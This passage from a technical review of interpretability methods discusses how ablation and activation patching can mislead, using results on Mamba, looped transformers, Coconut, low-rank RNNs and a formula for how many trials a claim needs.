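The bracket task gives better evidence because the deletions came before the last layer. Deleting 32 directions reduced performance by 83% in the transformer, 56% in Mamba and 67% in Mamba-2, compared with 1% to 4% for random subspaces. The comparison is weaker for the LSTM and GRU, where deleting random subspaces reduced performance by 28% and 14%. A random subspace is also a weak control, because deleting it removes only part of any given direction. Deleting 100 random dimensions out of 128 leaves, on average, 22% of a vector's squared length.

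An ablation can also have almost no effect because it removes very little. In a pretrained Mamba model with 130 million parameters, fine-tuned on parity, deleting the probe's direction reduced performance by 0.02%, but the state varied no more along that direction than along a random one. Deleting about 255 of 768 directions reduced performance by 89%, compared with 1% for a random subspace. Results varied widely between training runs, and all of them come from a single preprint.

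### Content that the model rebuilds

A model can also restore what an ablation removed. Looped transformers apply the same layers to a text several times, carrying a hidden state from one loop to the next instead of from one token to the next. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) studied Ouro-2.6B, which runs through its 48 layers four times. They used averaged Jacobians to find the direction for a concept that the answer depended on, then removed that direction from the state.

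| Removed from Ouro's state | Loops affected | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| One concept direction | 2 only | 42 of 42 |
| One concept direction | All in the ablation range | 71% |
| Ten directions | 2 only | 6 of 42 |

Removing ten directions that belonged to random words left 87% to 97% of the answers intact across the three models in the study.

Another experiment shows that later loops can undo a change. Wang and Reid replaced one concept with another in loop 2 and tracked the answer that the new concept implied. In the trials where the final answer did not change, the new answer's median rank among all tokens was 7 at the end of loop 2 but had fallen to 44 by loop 4, when the original answer was back at rank 1. Replacing the concept in loops 2 to 4 changed the final answer in 38% of trials, compared with 21% for loop 2 alone. An experimenter who suspects this kind of repair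 can test for it by repeating the ablation at every later step.

The comparison between one direction and ten has a weakness. At each position, Wang and Reid chose the ten directions that best reconstructed the state, whereas they fixed the random directions in advance. Ablating the chosen ten probably removed a longer vector, which could explain some of the difference. A control that removed a vector of equal length would show whether it does.

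Huginn, another looped model, repeats a small group of layers 16 times and receives the encoded input again each time. Removing ten directions near the end left 0 of 28 answers correct, but removing them slightly earlier left 27 correct. In all 30 tests, replacing the repeated input with another prompt's, even from the twelfth repetition on, changed the answer to that prompt's answer. The model therefore keeps recomputing its state from the input, which can erase an earlier ablation. Wang and Reid also warn about tasks that a model can barely do. Huginn's accuracy on two of the tasks was only 28% and 44% before any intervention, so an intervention had little to disrupt.

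Language models that reason in hidden states instead of words may have another way to reach the answer. Coconut feeds a hidden state back in as its next input, and these states are called latent thoughts. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) removed all latent thoughts from versions of Coconut based on GPT-2 small. Accuracy fell from 98.0% to 97.8% on a task that involves following links in a graph, and from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic.

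They also patched latent thoughts from one prompt's run into a run on a different prompt. On the graph task, this recovered none of the original output, but patching the prompt positions recovered much of it. On arithmetic, patching a single thought recovered little, but patching all the thoughts together had a strong effect.

Ablation tests whether the model can perform well without its latent thoughts, while patching tests whether the thoughts influence the output when they are present. A model could use its thoughts and still perform well without them. Removing them can also unexpectedly improve performance, as it did for a Coconut variant with a disturbed training schedule, which went from 30.8% to 39.1% on arithmetic.

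### Changing the step size or suppressing the output

Two interventions on the same unit can remove different things. Jiang and Zhang selected Mamba-2 heads whose step size rises at the marker that opens a text. The step size controls how strongly a head writes the current token and how much of its old state it keeps. In separate interventions, they removed the input-dependent part of the step size, set that part to its median, or suppressed the heads' output. The table gives the increase in prediction loss in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

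| Model and tokens scored | Input-dependent part removed | Set to median | Output suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, first eight tokens | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.49 |
| 1.3 billion parameters, newlines | −0.08 | −0.03 | 3.74 |
| 2.7 billion parameters, first eight tokens | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.73 |
| 2.7 billion parameters, newlines | 0.16 | 0.16 | 7.32 |

An increase of 0.16 nats lowers the probability of the correct token by about 15%, while one of 7.3 nats divides it by about 1,500. Someone who changed only the step size might have concluded that these heads hardly matter.

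The step-size intervention leaves a learned constant in place, so the heads continue to write, store and read. The near-zero effect therefore shows only that token-to-token variation in the step size matters little for these predictions. In Mamba-1, Jiang and Zhang set the entire step size to zero, so the selected channels kept their old state and wrote nothing new. The loss on the first eight tokens rose by 3.02 nats in the smaller model and 1.71 in the larger.

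Suppressing the output removes both the hidden state's contribution and the term $D\,u_t$, which passes the current input directly to the output. Setting only the state to zero would measure the state's contribution separately.

Even when suppressing the selected heads has a large effect, suppressing other heads can have one too. Jiang and Zhang chose a second set by overall activation, which shared 13 of 254 heads with the first in the larger model. Compared with random sets, suppressing the first set raised the loss on the first eight tokens by 1.70 nats, and suppressing the second raised it by 2.40 nats. For newlines, each set still had an effect without the shared heads (6.58 and 1.68 nats). These results also come from one preprint.

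### Patching that activates a dormant direction

As the toy network of Makelov and colleagues showed, patching can also have an effect by changing a dormant direction. In the general case, the experimenter patches along an equal mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction, which are perpendicular and of length 1:

$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}).$$

The patch copies half of the runs' difference along the disconnected direction into the dormant one.

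Makelov and colleagues do not make the comparison with control theory, but their two directions resemble two parts of the Kalman decomposition. The disconnected direction is like the controllable but unobservable part, and the dormant direction is like the uncontrollable but observable part. In the four-mode layer, these are modes 2 and 3, and patching either one alone has no effect. Patching along $v = (0,1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ changes the output $k$ steps later by

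$$0.7^k\,\frac{m_2^{\text{source}}-m_2}{2}.$$

If mode 2 differs by 2 between the runs, the output changes by 1 immediately. A dormant direction resembles mode 3 in that it stays constant on the inputs the experimenter tested, but another input might change it, while no input can change mode 3.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects to calling this an illusion. They argue that inputs normally vary a network's activations along some directions that the next layer ignores. A direction that really represents a concept can therefore have a component that the next layer ignores, so finding such a component does not discredit the direction.

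Their example is the toy network with hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and output $2h_2 + h_3$. Makelov and colleagues consider the third unit the true carrier of $x$. Its direction, $(0,0,1)$, splits into a read part, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and an unread part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$. Patching the third unit from a run with $x=5$ into a run with $x=1$ changes the output from 1 to 5. In Wu and colleagues' calculation, patching along the read part alone raises the output only to 1.8. A test that requires both patches to have the same effect would therefore reject the third unit as the carrier of $x$.

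This result depends on using a read part of length 0.45, but patching normally uses a vector of length 1. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues rescale the parts. Rescaling removes the discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make the discrepancy larger. The patch then adds $(0, 1.6, 0.8)$ to the state, and the output is 5. But the misleading diagonal between the first two units also passes the rescaled test, because its read part points the same way. The test therefore cannot distinguish a true carrier from a misleading direction when there is only one output. It can be more informative in GPT-2, where the relevant matrix has 768 outputs.

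Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Patches in this type of layer switched the answer to the intended name in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model does the original task correctly 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues measured how far the model's preference for the correct name fell, and that preference can fall by almost half without reversing. The same intervention can therefore have a large effect by one measure and almost none by the other.

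### Directions that matter once training resumes

A direction that cannot affect any output of a fixed model may still affect what the model learns next. Suppose the state is $(1,3)$ and the readout is $(1,0)$, so the output is 1 and ablating the second unit changes nothing. Now train the readout for one step towards a target of 2, with half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1. The change in the readout is proportional to the state:

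$$0.1\times(2-1)\times(1,3) = (0.1,\,0.3).$$

The new readout is $(1.1, 0.3)$ and the output is 2. If the second unit had been held at zero throughout, the new readout would be $(1.1, 0)$ and the output would be 1.1.

Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, worked out this effect for linear networks of $N$ units whose recurrent matrix has rank 1:

$$\dot h = -h + \tfrac1N\,u\,v^\top h + m\,x, \qquad y = \tfrac1N\,z^\top h.$$

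When the state starts at zero, the output depends on the four weight vectors only through the products $z^\top m$, $z^\top u$, $v^\top m$ and $v^\top u$. Learning by gradient descent also depends on $m^\top u$, $z^\top v$ and the squared lengths of all four vectors. Ger and Barak call these six quantities loss-invisible.

Ger and Barak built two networks with the same four visible products but different values of $m^\top u$ and $\|u\|^2$. The networks' outputs were identical, even with noise added to the input. When training resumed, only one network's loss stayed on a plateau for a while. Ger and Barak also describe the hidden activity as identical, but this can be true only of the amounts of $m$ and $u$ in the state. The squared length of the whole state depends on $m^\top u$ and $\|u\|^2$, so someone who recorded every unit could tell the networks apart.

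Invisible quantities do not always retain the effects of earlier training. When Ger and Barak trained a linear network on one task, then another, then the first again, plain gradient descent returned the invisible quantities to their earlier values. Noise in the training targets made them drift while the visible products stayed almost unchanged. Anyone who plans to remove an apparently unused direction before fine-tuning a model should therefore compare fine-tuned copies with and without it.

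### What a finite experiment can certify

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, give a general formula for how many noisy measurements it takes to establish a claim about a network. Let $D^*$ be the information per trial, under the best choice of trials, that separates the true mechanism from the closest one for which the claim is false. If $D^* = 0$, no amount of data can certify the claim. If $D^*$ is positive, certifying the claim with error probability $\alpha$ takes at least

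$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials on average.

To apply this to an ablation, suppose that each run measures a single output change with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.05, and that the true change is 0.02. For the claim that the change is below 0.05,

$$D^* = \frac{(0.05-0.02)^2}{2\times0.05^2} = 0.18,$$

so at an error probability of 5% the experimenter needs at least 17 runs on average. For the claim that the change is below 0.03, $D^*$ is 0.02 and the number rises to 150. The cost grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true value and the claimed limit. An experimenter should therefore choose the largest limit that would still count as negligible for the purpose at hand.

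He and colleagues also trained 30 gated recurrent networks to track parity, and all of them reached 100% accuracy. In each network, they looked for the smallest set of hidden units that, when patched from another run, made the output follow that run's parity more than 90% of the time. The smallest set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. An experimenter who patched one unit at a time would therefore have found no carrier of parity in any of the networks. A null result in one network also may not hold in another with the same accuracy.

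He and colleagues tested claims about the internal circuits of seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Before testing, they registered the claims and the number of interventions they expected to need. They certified 220 of the 223 claims, and for 89% of those the number of interventions fell within the predicted range. This work is a single preprint, and its guarantees apply only to the interventions and prompts that each experiment covers.
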